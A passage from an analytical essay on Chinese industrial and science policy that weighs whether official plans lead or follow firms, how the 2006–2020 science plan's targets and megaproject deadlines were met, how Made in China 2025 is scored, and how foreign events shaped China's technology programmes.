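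He matched the policies to the official classification of industries and compared about 560 narrow sectors of mining, manufacturing and utilities. For each policy, he estimated how much investment growth in the targeted sectors differed from growth in other sectors, after allowing for profitability, sales growth, ownership and investment per employee. The table gives the differences in percentage points, leaving out those too small to distinguish from chance.

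| Policy | Issued | 2012–2015 | 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Various sector policies | 2004–2009 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Strategic emerging industries | 2010 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Twelfth five-year plan | 2011 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Made in China 2025, a manufacturing programme | May 2015 | 32 higher | 13 lower |
| Supply-side reform, aimed at excess steel and coal capacity | November 2015 | 53 lower | 18 lower |
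| Thirteenth five-year plan | 2015–2016 | No clear difference | 16 lower |

Holz concludes that when policies mattered at all, investment changed before the policy did. Steel and coal companies, for instance, had been cutting investment for years before the government called for less capacity. In 2012–2015, profits were a better guide to investment than policies were. Each extra percentage point of return on assets went with about two percentage points more investment growth.

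He also doubts that Beijing has the means to direct much investment. Organisations directly under the central government accounted for 13.3 percent of fixed investment in 2003 and only 4.1 percent in 2017. In manufacturing, private companies made 78 percent of the investment in 2015 and state-controlled ones 7 percent. Some of the fastest growth was in furniture, which none of the policies favoured. Investment in oil and gas extraction fell by 23 percent between 2015 and 2017, although the thirteenth plan supported it.

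The evidence on timing is more mixed than the study's title suggests. The State Council issued Made in China 2025 in May 2015, and Holz's first period includes the whole of that year, so some of the "earlier" investment may have come after the policy. The later slowdown doesn't show that the policy failed either, because industries that had just boomed may have slowed anyway. When Holz includes all six policies in a single calculation, the industries on the 2010 list show faster investment growth in 2015–2017, by about 19 points. He wonders whether the policy could have caused an effect that late, but the State Council had set targets for those industries for 2015 and 2020, so a delay of five to seven years isn't implausible.

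A bigger difficulty is that the official classification has no category for several of the industries China was trying to promote. It has no separate sector for electric vehicles, and the closest match for biotechnology is a small category of advisory services. Investment figures for aerospace manufacturing are missing. A policy might also move money between kinds of projects within a sector, which the sector's total would not show. Even with profitability and the other factors included, the calculations explain less than a tenth of the variation in investment growth in the first period and less than a fifth in the second.

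Holz acknowledges most of these problems and names the telecoms company Huawei, the state train maker CRRC, solar panels and shipbuilding as apparent exceptions. He suggests that policies may have an effect when a department can put serious money behind a particular aim. That describes megaprojects fairly well, so his study is much better evidence about long lists of favoured industries than about the programmes that the central government funds and runs itself.

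### How a field gets onto the list

*Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein, 2026) describes how officials sort industries by stage. They call a field a "future industry" if its technology still needs major breakthroughs and it has no business model yet. The field becomes an "emerging industry" once scientists and companies have turned the technology into a product that can sell.

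The 2010 list of strategic emerging industries had seven entries, including biotechnology and new-energy vehicles (mostly electric cars). The 2023 version had nine and was otherwise little changed. Future industries did not appear as a category in the five-year plans until the fourteenth. In 2024 the industry ministry named ten, including quantum computing, humanoid robots, brain–computer interfaces and 6G equipment.

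For emerging industries, then, following the market is close to official policy. Some rewards also follow the market. Officials certify firms as an industrial cluster after they have gathered in one place, and name a company a "manufacturing champion" after it has won a significant share of the world market. BYD, the electric-car maker, received the title in 2023, when it was already expanding abroad.

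The list of future industries is harder to explain as a response to firms and markets, because it names fields that don't have sales yet. Officials may be copying foreign governments or their own scientists, but they can't simply be following company sales. A target year for an emerging industry depends on how fast companies can expand production, which planners can estimate from existing factories, while a target year for a future industry depends on a discovery.

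### What 770,000 policy documents add

Fang, Li and Lu (2025), in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, avoid some of Holz's problems by working on a far larger scale. They collected 3 million documents (3.3 million according to the current abstract) issued by central, provincial and city governments between 2000 and 2022, and used large language models to pick out about 770,000 industrial policies. The models also recorded which industries each policy targeted and what kind of help it offered. To limit invented answers, the researchers made the models quote the relevant passages, combined the responses of several models for the most important tasks and checked a random sample themselves.

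Their findings support the idea that local governments follow firms. A city targets only about 7 percent of industries in an average year, and it tends to choose those in which its companies are already relatively strong. Richer cities follow this pattern more consistently than poorer ones.

Cities also copy their superiors' choice of industries, following their province more closely than Beijing and usually in the same year. Before 2013, central choices had almost no detectable influence on cities once the province's choices were taken into account. The influence became clear afterwards, as Xi Jinping's government centralised power. This matters for Holz's results because his data end in 2017, only a few years after cities began to follow Beijing more closely.

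Cities were generally the first to try new tools such as industrial investment funds, which provinces and the central government adopted later. So even where Beijing chose the industry, it often copied its methods from cities.

Other things being equal, an industry that a city targeted one year was about 45 percent more likely to be on its list the next, based on the study's persistence coefficient of 0.37. The link weakened when the city got a new mayor or Party secretary, so it would help a company relying on a local plan to know when the mayor is due to leave. Leaders who had moved from another city also tended to target some of the industries that city had favoured.

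Fang and colleagues found that the rate at which firms entered an industry rose the year before a city issued a policy supporting it. Officials may have noticed a boom and decided to support it, or entrepreneurs may have heard that support was coming and entered early. The researchers lean towards the second explanation, but their data can't show which is right, and they describe their findings as "only descriptive".

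Government money, by contrast, came after the policy. On average, firms in a supported industry received about 6 percent more in subsidies and were 2.3 percentage points more likely to have long-term debt. The effect on productivity was positive but short-lived. Cities that joined late gained less. Their policies attracted smaller new firms, and existing companies saw weaker gains in revenue and profit, or even losses. Planners who follow a successful industry can easily fund too much of it.

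### What a late plan can still supply

Electric cars show how hard it can be to tell whether the state or firms moved first. Schindowski and colleagues trace the industry to 2001, when the science ministry began a research project on electric vehicles under the 863 programme, mainly because China was worried about its dependence on imported oil. Meanwhile, BYD and ATL were making lithium-ion batteries for phones and music players. By 2010, when the State Council put new-energy vehicles on its list, China accounted for about a third of world exports of these batteries. The listing therefore came very early for cars, though late for batteries.

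The first attempts to create demand went badly. In 2009 the government chose ten cities to put electric buses and taxis on their streets, and none met its target. Some manufacturers collected subsidies for cars that had no battery or that nobody drove. From 2016 officials put more effort into charging stations, which they planned to build slightly ahead of demand. Several big cities also auctioned licence plates for petrol cars, sometimes for as much as the car cost, and exempted electric ones. Electric car sales grew roughly tenfold between 2020 and 2024.

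Schindowski and colleagues don't try to measure how much each policy contributed. But a battery company could not have built a national charging network or changed the rules on licence plates on its own. The state also controls much of the supply of land, permits and bank loans, so companies may need a place on an official list to get them, even if they had the idea first. A late plan can therefore bring a date forward without having set the direction.

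The reply is stronger still for industries where the state is the main customer. Chen and Tang (2025), in *When China's Industrial Policy Works — and When It Doesn't*, credit the success of high-speed rail to the Ministry of Railways. In 2005 the ministry took purchasing away from its regional bureaus and became the only buyer of trains in China. It bought only from joint ventures with Chinese firms, and refused to pay if the Chinese partner had not mastered the technology. Siemens, one of the foreign suppliers, cut its technology fee from 390 million euros to 80 million.

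Train makers had no private market to follow, because their customer was the ministry. Even so, the plan followed earlier efforts, in this case by a government agency. Chen and Tang report that the ministry had been pushing high-speed projects since 1995 without support from the top leadership, which approved the national rail network plan only in 2004.

Conventional cars had an early place in China's plans, but that didn't produce a world-class car. The Party proposed them as a "pillar" industry in 1985, and the government issued special policies for them in 1994 and 2004, yet Chinese manufacturers failed to catch up with foreign engines. Chen and Tang blame the lack of a single powerful agency to coordinate the effort. That may be right, but two cases can't prove it, and a ministry that buys trains has an easier task than one that must persuade millions of drivers.

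The view that plans follow firms and markets fits space, nuclear power and large aircraft worst. The state pays for most of the development and decides who may take part, and for decades there were few private investors for it to follow. After Zhu Rongji's cuts, private and foreign investors took up chipmaking, but no private company took over the airliner project. Holz's figures are of little use for such fields, since they leave out aerospace and state companies dominate electricity.

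### How to tell leading from following

Researchers can test this view by comparing spending on a field for several years before and after officials list it, and doing the same for a similar field they left out. If private investment was already rising and continues at the same pace, the planners were probably recording a trend. If it rises only after the listing, and only in the listed field, the plan probably had some effect. Holz cites research by Wu, Zhu and Groenewold with results close to the second pattern. Industries favoured in five-year plans grew faster, but only while the plan was running.

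Such a comparison would need to start from the plan's first drafts or pilot projects, because well-connected companies may learn what is in a plan long before the public does. Otherwise, investment that the plan prompted will look like investment that the plan copied. Researchers would also need to separate government money from private money, since a jump in state spending on fusion after a plan lists it means something different from a jump in venture capital.

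Researchers also need fields whose output statisticians can measure. The 2010 policy set a target for strategic emerging industries to produce 8 percent of GDP by 2015. In an earlier version of his study, Holz points out that nobody can check this from the official statistical categories. By 2016 the list of these industries covered some 4,000 products and services, so officials will nearly always be able to find one that succeeded.

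A simpler test for a target year is to compare it with what companies and independent engineers were forecasting when planners chose it. If they all expected the same year, the official date adds little to their forecasts, even if China meets it. This test should be easiest to apply in industries with many private investors, including AI. There would be much better evidence that the plan made a difference if China greatly increased state funding and then met a date that everyone outside the government had thought too early.

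## The 2006–2020 science plan and whether its deadlines were met

The 2006–2020 science plan is the best test of how reliable China's target dates are, because it ran its full fifteen years and outsiders have had time to check the results. Some of its goals were precise enough for anyone to check, but others were so loose that failure would be hard to prove.

### The quarrel over megaprojects

Officials took about three years to prepare the plan, a year longer than intended. According to *China's Fifteen-Year Plan for Science and Technology* (Schwaag Serger and Breidne, 2007), China's academies of sciences, engineering and social sciences reviewed the 2,000 experts' finished studies, and the science ministry then spent a year drafting the plan. Leaders thought the draft was too vague, and Premier Wen Jiabao's intervention added another six months.

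One of the main disputes was over megaprojects. Supporters could point to the nuclear and space programmes of the 1950s and 1960s. According to Cao and colleagues, opposition came largely from Chinese life scientists working in the United States. In July 2004 a group of them told Wen that China's existing national programmes funded biology unfairly and inefficiently, and that ministry officials' preferences too often counted for more than scientists'. They feared the new plan would suffer if big projects took too much of the money.

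A few months later three biologists went further. In a Chinese-language supplement to the journal Nature, they proposed that the government dissolve the science ministry or at least reduce its power over research funds. Mu-ming Poo, who directed a neuroscience institute in Shanghai, compared big projects to a planned economy and small grants for individual researchers to a market. He thought the big projects had often supported mediocre laboratories with good connections.

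The critics lost the argument about megaprojects, but the science ministry also lost some influence. Other agencies got most of the big engineering projects, and Naughton reports that the ministry's central megaproject office had only five employees. The ministry did keep the plan's programme for frontier technologies, which covered the same fields as the existing 863 programme, except that "advanced manufacturing" had replaced "automation". This part of the 2006 plan mostly continued the existing course under a new title, as one would expect if planning inertia is strong.

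### What the plan fixed

The public text of the plan, the State Council's *The National Medium- and Long-Term Program for Science and Technology Development (2006-2020)*, contains five numerical goals for 2020:

- research intensity of at least 2.5 percent
- a contribution from scientific and technical progress of at least 60 percent of economic growth
- dependence on imported technology of no more than 30 percent
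- a place in the world's top five for invention patents granted each year to a country's own nationals
- a place in the top five for citations of scientific papers

The State Council also announced four science programmes and 16 engineering megaprojects, but publicly named only 13 of the engineering projects. Naughton reports that internet sources identify the other three as the BeiDou satellite navigation system, a laser-fusion project called Shenguang, and a hypersonic vehicle. The government has since acknowledged BeiDou.

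Agencies had to complete the megaprojects "within a set period of time", but the State Council published no dates. It kept the right to review each project before work began, and to speed it up or slow it down as national needs changed. Officials approved the first completely new megaproject in April 2008 and the last in May 2010, little more than ten years before the plan ended.

Naughton lists what each project was supposed to achieve, drawing mostly on Chinese press reports from 2009 and 2010. Only BeiDou's goal includes a date, and its source was published in 2012, six years into the plan.

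| Megaproject | Stated goal | Date in the goal |
|---|---|---|
| BeiDou navigation | A network of 30 satellites | 2020 |
| Large airliner | Design and build the C919, China's first large passenger jet | None |
| Advanced reactors | A first commercial plant with a large pressurised-water reactor, and a demonstration plant with a high-temperature reactor | None |
| New drugs | 30 to 40 competitive drugs new to Chinese production | None |
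| Crop breeding | Better pest-resistant varieties | None |
| Infectious diseases | New vaccines and treatments for diseases such as HIV/AIDS and hepatitis | None |
| High-end machine tools | A better ability to make precision machinery | None |

Satellites are easy to count, but it would be very hard to show that China had failed to get better at making precision machinery, however long one waited. Even the figure for drugs seems to have come later, since the State Council's 2006 text contains only the phrase "major new drugs".

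The follow-up paperwork was much more exact. In June 2006 the State Council issued a list of 99 supporting policies, each with a lead agency and a named official, usually a vice-minister. Most also had deadlines, and nine of the eleven assignments that Schwaag Serger and Breidne reproduce were due by December 2006. The National Development and Reform Commission led 29 of the policies, the finance ministry 21 and the science ministry 17. Naughton argues that this division of labour brought the economic ministries back into industrial policy.

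Those deadlines, however, were for writing rules on matters such as tax breaks and government purchasing. Some ministries probably missed even these. In March 2007 the Yunnan Department of Science and Technology (2007) printed a handbook of the rules issued by then, and the handbook still described the 99 rules as due to come out one after another.

### Five goals and their results

On a generous count, China met four of the five numerical goals and missed only the one for research and development spending, which reached 2.4 percent of GDP in 2020. Of the four, it clearly met the goals for invention patents and citations. According to the government's science plan for 2011–2015, by 2010 China ranked third in the world for invention patents granted, ten years ahead of the deadline, and had risen from thirteenth to eighth for citations. It later reached second for citations.

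Whether China met the goal for technical progress is less certain. The official estimate of its contribution to growth rose from 40.9 percent in 2003 to 59.5 percent in 2019, half a point short of the 60 percent target with a year to go. But nobody can directly observe this contribution, which is an estimate of how much growth came from higher productivity. The World Bank and the State Council's own research centre (2019) found that productivity growth had fallen from 3.51 percent a year in the decade before the financial crisis to 1.55 percent in 2008–2017. Economic growth also slowed, but by much less than half, so it's hard to see how productivity's share of it could have risen so much.

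In 2016, China's dependence on foreign technology was still 31.2 percent, just above the plan's limit of 30 percent. The government stopped using the measure that year because it was misleading. It compared China's spending on imported technology with its spending on domestic research, so it fell whenever research spending rose, even if Chinese companies bought as much foreign technology as before. Over the life of the plan, China's annual payments for foreign intellectual property grew from $6.6 billion to $37.8 billion. Its income from its own intellectual property grew faster in percentage terms, from $0.2 billion to $8.5 billion, but the gap widened from about $6 billion to $29 billion.

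A country that is catching up needs to buy a lot of foreign technology, so higher spending on it isn't necessarily a bad sign. But it means officials could have formally met the target while companies relied on foreign patents more than ever.

Patent and paper counts have a related problem, often called Goodhart's law. Once people are rewarded for raising a figure, it becomes a worse guide to what it was meant to measure. Chinese local governments subsidised patents, and firms filed more to collect the money. Universities judged academics by their publications, which encouraged academics to publish minor papers. The central government later moved to abolish the patent subsidies and to give paper counts less weight.

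China still made real progress. Chinese inventors had 524 inventions patented in the United States, Europe and Japan together in 2005 and 5,323 in 2018, and China moved from thirteenth place to third. These patents are expensive, and their numbers are harder to inflate. The top-five goals were in the right direction, but they are a poor guide to how far China had come by 2020.

### Research intensity over five plans

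Research intensity is the only goal that can be followed through every five-year plan since 2006. The science plan also had an interim goal of 2 percent by 2010, up from about 1.3 percent, according to *Spending on R&D gets boost* (Wu, 2006). This matched the increase of 0.7 percentage points in the eleventh five-year plan.

| Plan | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eleventh (2006–2010) | 2% of GDP by 2010 | About 1.75% |
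| Twelfth (2011–2015) | Up 0.4 points, to about 2.2% by 2015 | About 2.1% |
| Thirteenth (2016–2020) | 2.5% by 2020 | 2.4% |
| Fourteenth (2021–2025) | Spending growth above 7% a year | About 10% a year; 2.8% of GDP in 2025 |
| Fifteenth (2026–2030) | Spending growth above 7% a year | Due in 2030 |

China missed its target for research spending as a share of GDP three times in a row, but not every miss reflected slow growth in spending. In 2010 it spent 698 billion yuan on research, 2.8 times as much as in 2005, which is growth of about 23 percent a year. It still missed the target because the economy more than doubled over the same period, measured in current prices. If the economy had grown by 88 percent, the same research spending would have met the target exactly.

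The missed 2020 target is harder to excuse. The pandemic held back GDP that year, which should have raised the ratio of research spending to GDP, and planners had fifteen years to prepare. They had also carried the 2.5 percent goal over into the thirteenth five-year plan, and the State Council's *National 13th Five-Year Plan for S&T Innovation* (2016) lists the 2006 science plan among the documents it is based on. Still, if the ratio rose steadily from 2.4 percent in 2020 to the 2.8 percent Xinhua reports for 2025, China passed 2.5 percent in 2022, only two years late.

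From the fourteenth plan onwards, planners set a growth rate for research spending instead. A booming economy can no longer cause a miss, which is an advantage, but the new target is also much less demanding. If research spending grew by 7 percent a year until 2030 and the economy by 5 percent, both in current prices, research intensity would reach about 3.1 percent. If the economy also grew by 7 percent, research intensity would stay at 2.8 percent and officials would still be very close to their target. The plan therefore doesn't ensure that China will devote a much larger share of its economy to research by 2030.

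Basic research accounted for about 5 percent of China's total research spending for two decades and reached 6 percent only in 2019, compared with 16.6 percent in the United States in 2018. The planners of 2006 also wanted the government to supply 40 percent of all research money between 2010 and 2020. The government's share fell from about 40 percent in 2000 to about 20 percent in 2019, because company spending grew much faster.

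Some of the company spending may not have been research, because firms could get tax breaks and other support by reporting more research spending. Stuart and Wang (2016) found that more than half of the companies they sampled had reported materially different profits to the science ministry and to the agency that registers businesses. Although this evidence concerns profits rather than research spending, it suggests that companies reported whatever figures benefited them most.

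### Four megaprojects and their dates

In early 2016, ten years into the plan, Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, published a progress report. Xu Jianguo, who ran the megaprojects office, told the paper that the government would adjust the projects' priorities but ensure they met their main objectives by 2020. That year the government also announced a further set of megaprojects for 2030. More than 200,000 people were working on the original megaprojects, so many people had a reason to keep them going.

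The table compares the results of four of the projects with any dates that officials or companies had announced in advance. Most of the results come from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025* (2025), a staff report on China's industrial targets.

| Project | Date set in advance | Actual date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeiDou, full network | 2020 | June 2020 | None |
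| C919, first flight | 2016 | 2017 | One year |
| C919, first delivery | 2019 | December 2022 | About three years |
| High-temperature reactor | None published; the plan ended in 2020 | December 2023 | Three years after the plan ended |
| New drugs, at least 30 | None published; the plan ended in 2020 | 2022 at the latest | Two years at most |

BeiDou, China's global satellite navigation network, is the clearest success. China finished it in the target year, and it now has almost twice as many satellites as the American GPS.

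The airliner dates come from 2015, when the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China, or COMAC, unveiled the C919. They understate the delay, because the company had earlier hoped to deliver the plane in 2016, about six years before it did. The Commission gives 2023 for the first delivery, but China Eastern Airlines received the plane in December 2022 and first carried passengers in it the following May. The jet is still in small-scale production, with 13 deliveries in 2024. COMAC also intended to have a Chinese engine for it, the CJ-1000A, on the market by 2025, but that engine is still in trials.

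None of this led anyone to cancel the airliner, although Premier Zhu Rongji had in effect cancelled its predecessor in the late 1990s. Naughton describes how officials setting up COMAC gave shares to rival state companies and the Shanghai government, partly to settle disputes over who would get the work. This probably helped the project survive, because everyone who might have lobbied for a different one then had a stake in it.

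The reactors are harder to judge because the megaproject covered two designs. The high-temperature reactor went into commercial operation in December 2023. The large pressurised-water reactor, the CAP1400, passed its pre-construction safety review only in February 2016. A pause in reactor approvals after 2011 accounts for some of the lost time. The Commission credits China with completing its first home-grown reactor in 2020, with more than 85 percent Chinese components. That reactor was a Hualong One, which was not one of the megaproject's two designs, but officials could still count it towards a goal as broad as "advanced reactors" even if the megaproject's own designs missed the deadline.

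Whether China met its goal for drugs depends on which approvals are counted. Chinese regulators approved three drugs in their most innovative category in 2015, four in 2016 and 26 in 2022. Those 33 approvals put China past the lower end of the goal by 2022, and it may well have got there earlier. American regulators have approved seven drugs from China since 2019. The megaproject funded drug companies, but from 2015 the government also made drug approval much faster. That reform, which was not part of the 2006 goal, may explain as much of the sudden rise in approvals as the funding does.

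### Why scorers disagree about Made in China 2025

The science plan set no numerical targets for many fields, but Made in China 2025, the manufacturing programme of 2015, has a roadmap with more than 250 targets. An advisory body drew it up with advice from 48 academics and over 400 industry experts. The government calls the roadmap non-binding, though senior officials endorsed it. Many of the programme's fields, including aircraft, machine tools and medicines, overlap with the megaprojects, so it provides a second and much larger sample of Chinese deadlines.

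Beijing has not published its own assessment, according to the South China Morning Post, and outside assessments differ widely. In 2024 the newspaper counted 86 percent of the targets as achieved. The Commission concluded in November 2025 that China had broadly met its goals in about half of the sectors. The European Chamber of Commerce in China saw clear technological leadership in only three of the ten sectors, NBC Connecticut reported: shipbuilding, high-speed rail and electric cars.

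The success rate depends heavily on which targets are scored. The Commission's sector tables contain 40 of the more important ones, and adding them up gives 14 met, 19 missed, five with mixed results and two that are too broad to judge. Seven of the misses are in aviation. About a third of these targets were therefore met, compared with 86 percent of the 260 targets on the newspaper's list, which came from the same roadmap. The newspaper counts an easy technical milestone the same as a wide-body airliner, while the Commission concentrates on market shares and other headline goals, which tend to be harder.

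The targets were also uneven from the start. In shipbuilding and high-speed rail they mostly followed existing trends, so planners there seem to have predicted progress more than they directed it. In other industries, political leaders wanted China to make 70 percent of its basic components and materials, and experts probably raised their figures to fit. Under the roadmap, for example, domestic chip suppliers were to meet half of China's demand by 2020, but they met about 17 percent.

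Analysts also disagree about what counts as success. *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025), a study by the consultancy Rhodium Group for the US Chamber of Commerce, graded each sector on four measures: dependence on imports, dependence on foreign firms, technological leadership and global competitiveness. The grades describe where China stood in 2023, regardless of the roadmap's targets, and sometimes reverse the Commission's results.

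| Sector | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission: most targets met? | Grades from Boullenois and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical equipment | Yes | Four strong |
| Electric and fuel-saving vehicles | Yes | Four mixed |
| Drugs and medical devices | Yes | Two mixed, two weak |
| Rail equipment | No | Four strong |
| Farm machinery | No | Two strong, two mixed |

China has by far the world's largest high-speed rail network and makes its own trains. But the roadmap called for 40 percent of the industry's sales to be abroad by 2025, and the state train maker reached only 16 percent, largely because it had so much work at home. In farm machinery, Chinese-made equipment had 90 percent of the domestic market in both 2016 and 2023, short of a target of 95. Both industries missed their targets, but both count as successes if the measure is whether China depends on foreign trains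 or small tractors.

China planned to sell three million home-grown electric and hybrid cars a year by 2025 and had already sold 3.5 million in 2021. Boullenois and colleagues still graded the vehicle sector as mixed because they averaged across many products, including components in which foreign firms remain strong.

The roadmap's self-sufficiency targets are also inconsistent about what counts as Chinese, sometimes referring to goods made in China by any company and sometimes to goods made by Chinese firms. One executive told Boullenois and colleagues that foreign companies had been "quietly told" their local factories could count. In robotics, China met its goal of having at least one of the world's top five companies because the appliance maker Midea had bought the German firm Kuka in 2016. Meeting the goal this way is little evidence of whether Chinese engineers were on schedule.

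Summaries can also overstate the evidence. The preface to Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* cites a study by Boullenois and colleagues as proof that results matched the original ambitions "to a striking degree", but the study's table has more mixed grades than strong ones.

The Commission's method is the most useful for judging dates because it compares each target with its deadline. Its results suggest that a headline target in a Chinese industrial roadmap is more likely to be missed than met on time, but that progress is often rapid even when a target is missed. For instance, Chinese firms missed their target of 70 percent of the domestic robot market but nearly tripled their share in nine years, to 52 percent.

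### Clear goals and state customers

One explanation for this uneven record is that big state projects do best when they have a single concrete goal and the state uses the result. Managers then know what they are building and don't have to persuade anyone to buy it. When a project has a vague goal and private customers, its money tends to be spread across many recipients. Naughton's account of the megaprojects fits this explanation. The space programme was one integrated effort, whereas the project for core electronic components worked more like a funding agency, giving contracts to many companies and institutes.

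The space programme is the best evidence for this explanation. China finished BeiDou, brought back lunar samples in 2020 and landed a rover on Mars in 2021, all on schedule. Its space station was due in 2020 and was completed in 2022. Machine tools support the explanation as a contrasting case. Thousands of private factories buy them, the megaproject had no definite end, and Chinese firms have just under a third of the domestic market for computer-controlled machine tools, compared with a target of 80 percent for 2025.

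The state was also the buyer in mobile networks, if state-owned companies count as part of the state. Science and Technology Daily credits the broadband megaproject with helping China Mobile, a state-owned operator, build the world's largest 4G network on a standard whose development China had led. Consumers paid for the service, but China Mobile had to buy the new equipment, and it answered to the government.

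Other cases fit badly. The new-drugs project had a loose goal and involved many private companies, yet China now produces innovative drugs at a rate few people expected in 2006. Electric cars did better than almost anything else in the roadmap, although most buyers were private drivers. The government did a great deal to create that demand, so it was at least an indirect customer. Medical devices are harder to explain. Most large Chinese hospitals belong to the state, and officials pressed them to buy local equipment, but domestic suppliers provided only about 26 percent of medical imaging equipment in 2024. The target for high-value devices was 70 percent.

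The C919 is the hardest test because it met both conditions, being a single aircraft that state-owned airlines were always going to buy. It still came years late, while BeiDou did not. The Commission attributes the delay to a few foreign companies that control the knowledge needed to build airliners and have kept it to themselves. A guaranteed state customer does little to overcome that obstacle. In high-speed rail, by contrast, foreign companies handed over much of their technology in return for access to the Chinese market.

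Projects with clear goals may also seem more successful partly because people can tell when those goals have been reached. A satellite network has an obvious end point, but a programme to improve drugs or machine tools does not, so even a successful one looks unfinished. To find out how much clear goals help projects succeed, and how much they just make success easier to recognise, researchers would need to choose a measure of success for the vaguer projects before looking at the results. Nobody seems to have done this for the 16 megaprojects.

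The explanation is therefore better at predicting whether China will finish a project than when. Officials have tended to continue projects through long delays when the goal is concrete and the state is the customer. Finishing a project doesn't ensure that the product can compete abroad. The C919 has a shorter range than rival jets and burns more fuel, only Chinese-owned airlines have placed firm orders, and European regulators don't expect to certify it before 2028.

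## Whether foreign advances and restrictions change the plans

Foreign companies delayed the C919's delivery but did not change China's decision to build it. Other foreign events seem to have had more effect on China's plans. Histories of Chinese technology policy repeatedly cite the American missile-defence programme of 1983, the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the financial crisis of 2008, a computer's victory at the board game Go in 2016, American restrictions on technology sales since 2018, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

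The table counts the months from each event to the Chinese decisions that people usually connect with it.

| Foreign event | Chinese plans beforehand | What changed | Delay in months | Did officials give a foreign cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Strategic Defense Initiative (March 1983) and Europe's Eureka (July 1985) | Officials were already studying new technologies for the seventh plan | New 863 programme, with 10 billion yuan | 43 after the first, 15 after the second | Yes |
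| Embassy bombing (May 1999) | Heavy investment in conventional missiles | Higher priority and more money for missiles, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons | 20 to the start of the next five-year plan; the search for weapons began earlier | Yes, inside the military |
| Financial crisis (September 2008) | Megaprojects just starting | Megaproject spending up from 6 to 33 billion yuan in 2009; emerging-industries programme | 14 to the programme's announcement, 25 to the formal decision | Yes |
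| AlphaGo's win (March 2016) and US government AI reports (October 2016) | AI was one field among several | AI megaproject, then a national AI plan | 11 and 16 after AlphaGo; 4 and 9 after the reports | Only foreign competition in general |
| US ban on sales to ZTE (April 2018) | Planners already complained of dependence on foreign technology | Self-reliance moved to the centre of the fourteenth plan | 30 | Indirectly |
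| US controls on advanced chips (October 2022) | Self-reliance already central | Third state chip fund; "extraordinary measures" in the recommendations for the fifteenth plan | 19 and 36 | Indirectly |
| ChatGPT (November 2022) | National AI plan of 2017 in force | Party leaders' call to develop general-purpose AI; AI Plus | 5 and 33 | Not by name |

In every row, the Chinese government added money, priority or a new programme but, as far as the public record shows, did not move a target year it had already published. The delays vary too much to support a general rule, and several of the decisions were under way before the event that supposedly caused them.

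### Star Wars and the 863 programme

President Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, soon nicknamed Star Wars, on 23 March 1983. It aimed to shield the United States from Soviet missiles, at a cost of $33 billion over six years, according to United Nations University's *The case of the US Strategic Defence Initiative*. In 1985 Western European governments started Eureka, a joint programme of mostly civilian research.

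On 3 March 1986 four Chinese scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, proposing that China track other countries' strategic high technology. According to a biography of one of them, the optics specialist Wang Daheng, the letter reached Deng by the "back door", through an assistant of Wang's who was Deng's son-in-law (Beijing Institute of Technology, 2023). On 5 March Deng called for a quick decision, and by November China had set up the 863 programme. Liu (2019), in the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly, gives the background as the US "Star Wars" missile defence programme, Europe's Eureka research programme and a Japanese ten-year science policy. *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, the official summary from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, also presents the programme as a response to global competition.

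This version leaves out Zhao Ziyang, the premier at the time. *The Futurists of Beijing* (Gewirtz, 2019) uses leaked Chinese documents to show that Zhao had been working on the question since October 1983, when he told officials that a worldwide "New Technological Revolution" was coming. He took the idea partly from *The Third Wave*, a bestseller by the American futurist Alvin Toffler. He set up two groups to plan a response, and by February 1984 a draft of the seventh five-year plan had a short section on it.

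In a 1986 note, Deng told Zhao to take charge. Zhao then oversaw the 124 experts who worked out the programme's 15 projects. He lost his post in 1989 after opposing martial law, and an official military publisher later printed an edited version of the note without Zhao's name. Chinese accounts of why a programme began can therefore mislead even when they quote an original document.

Gewirtz's account still includes foreign influence, since Toffler was American and Zhao talked about the need to compete with the United States, Western Europe and the Soviet Union. But it makes it hard to treat Star Wars as the moment China changed course. Star Wars probably had its main effect on an argument that Chinese officials were already having. Kankan News, a Shanghai news service, describes one side as wanting to invest in high technology at once and the other as wanting to build up the economy first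 and borrow technology from abroad. The four scientists warned that waiting ten or fifteen years, until China was richer, would be too late, and large American and European programmes made their case much easier to argue.

The Chinese government at first criticised Star Wars for extending the arms race into space. Zhan (2024), a historian of Chinese defence policy, finds that the government changed its position quickly once the scientists made their proposal. Even then, China didn't build a copy of Star Wars. Nearly a third of the 863 programme's money went to biotechnology and about a quarter to information technology, neither of which had much to do with missile defence.

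Deng was more generous than the scientists had expected. Xinmin Weekly reports that when officials asked the physicist Wang Ganchang how much the programme needed, he hesitated for a long time before suggesting 200 million yuan a year. The leadership approved 10 billion yuan in total. Spread evenly up to 2000, this would have come to about 700 million a year, or roughly a third of one percent of annual state spending at the time.

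The 863 programme also continued after the United States ended the Strategic Defense Initiative, its supposed cause, in 1993. China kept the programme until 2016, when it merged into a new funding scheme. By then the programme had its own laboratories and a ministry to defend it, and its purpose no longer depended on what the Americans were doing.

### The Belgrade embassy bombing

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States called it a mistake, which few people in China believed.

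In *Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham*, about her book *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025), the political scientist Fiona Cunningham argues that a nuclear-armed state looks urgently for new weapons after a crisis exposes its lack of leverage over an adversary. Without such a crisis, its leaders "simply implement existing plans". Jiang Zemin, then China's top leader, saw the bombing as one and ordered the military to find more leverage. Small groups of officers studied the war and recommended cyberattacks, anti-satellite weapons and precise conventional missiles.

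Jiang pushed for urgency but apparently had no strong views on which weapons to buy. The officers chose those, partly from work already under way. By January 1996 the military had finished a plan for the ninth five-year period that included heavy investment in conventional missiles. The bombing came later, so it can't explain that decision, though it may explain why missiles kept their priority when money was short.

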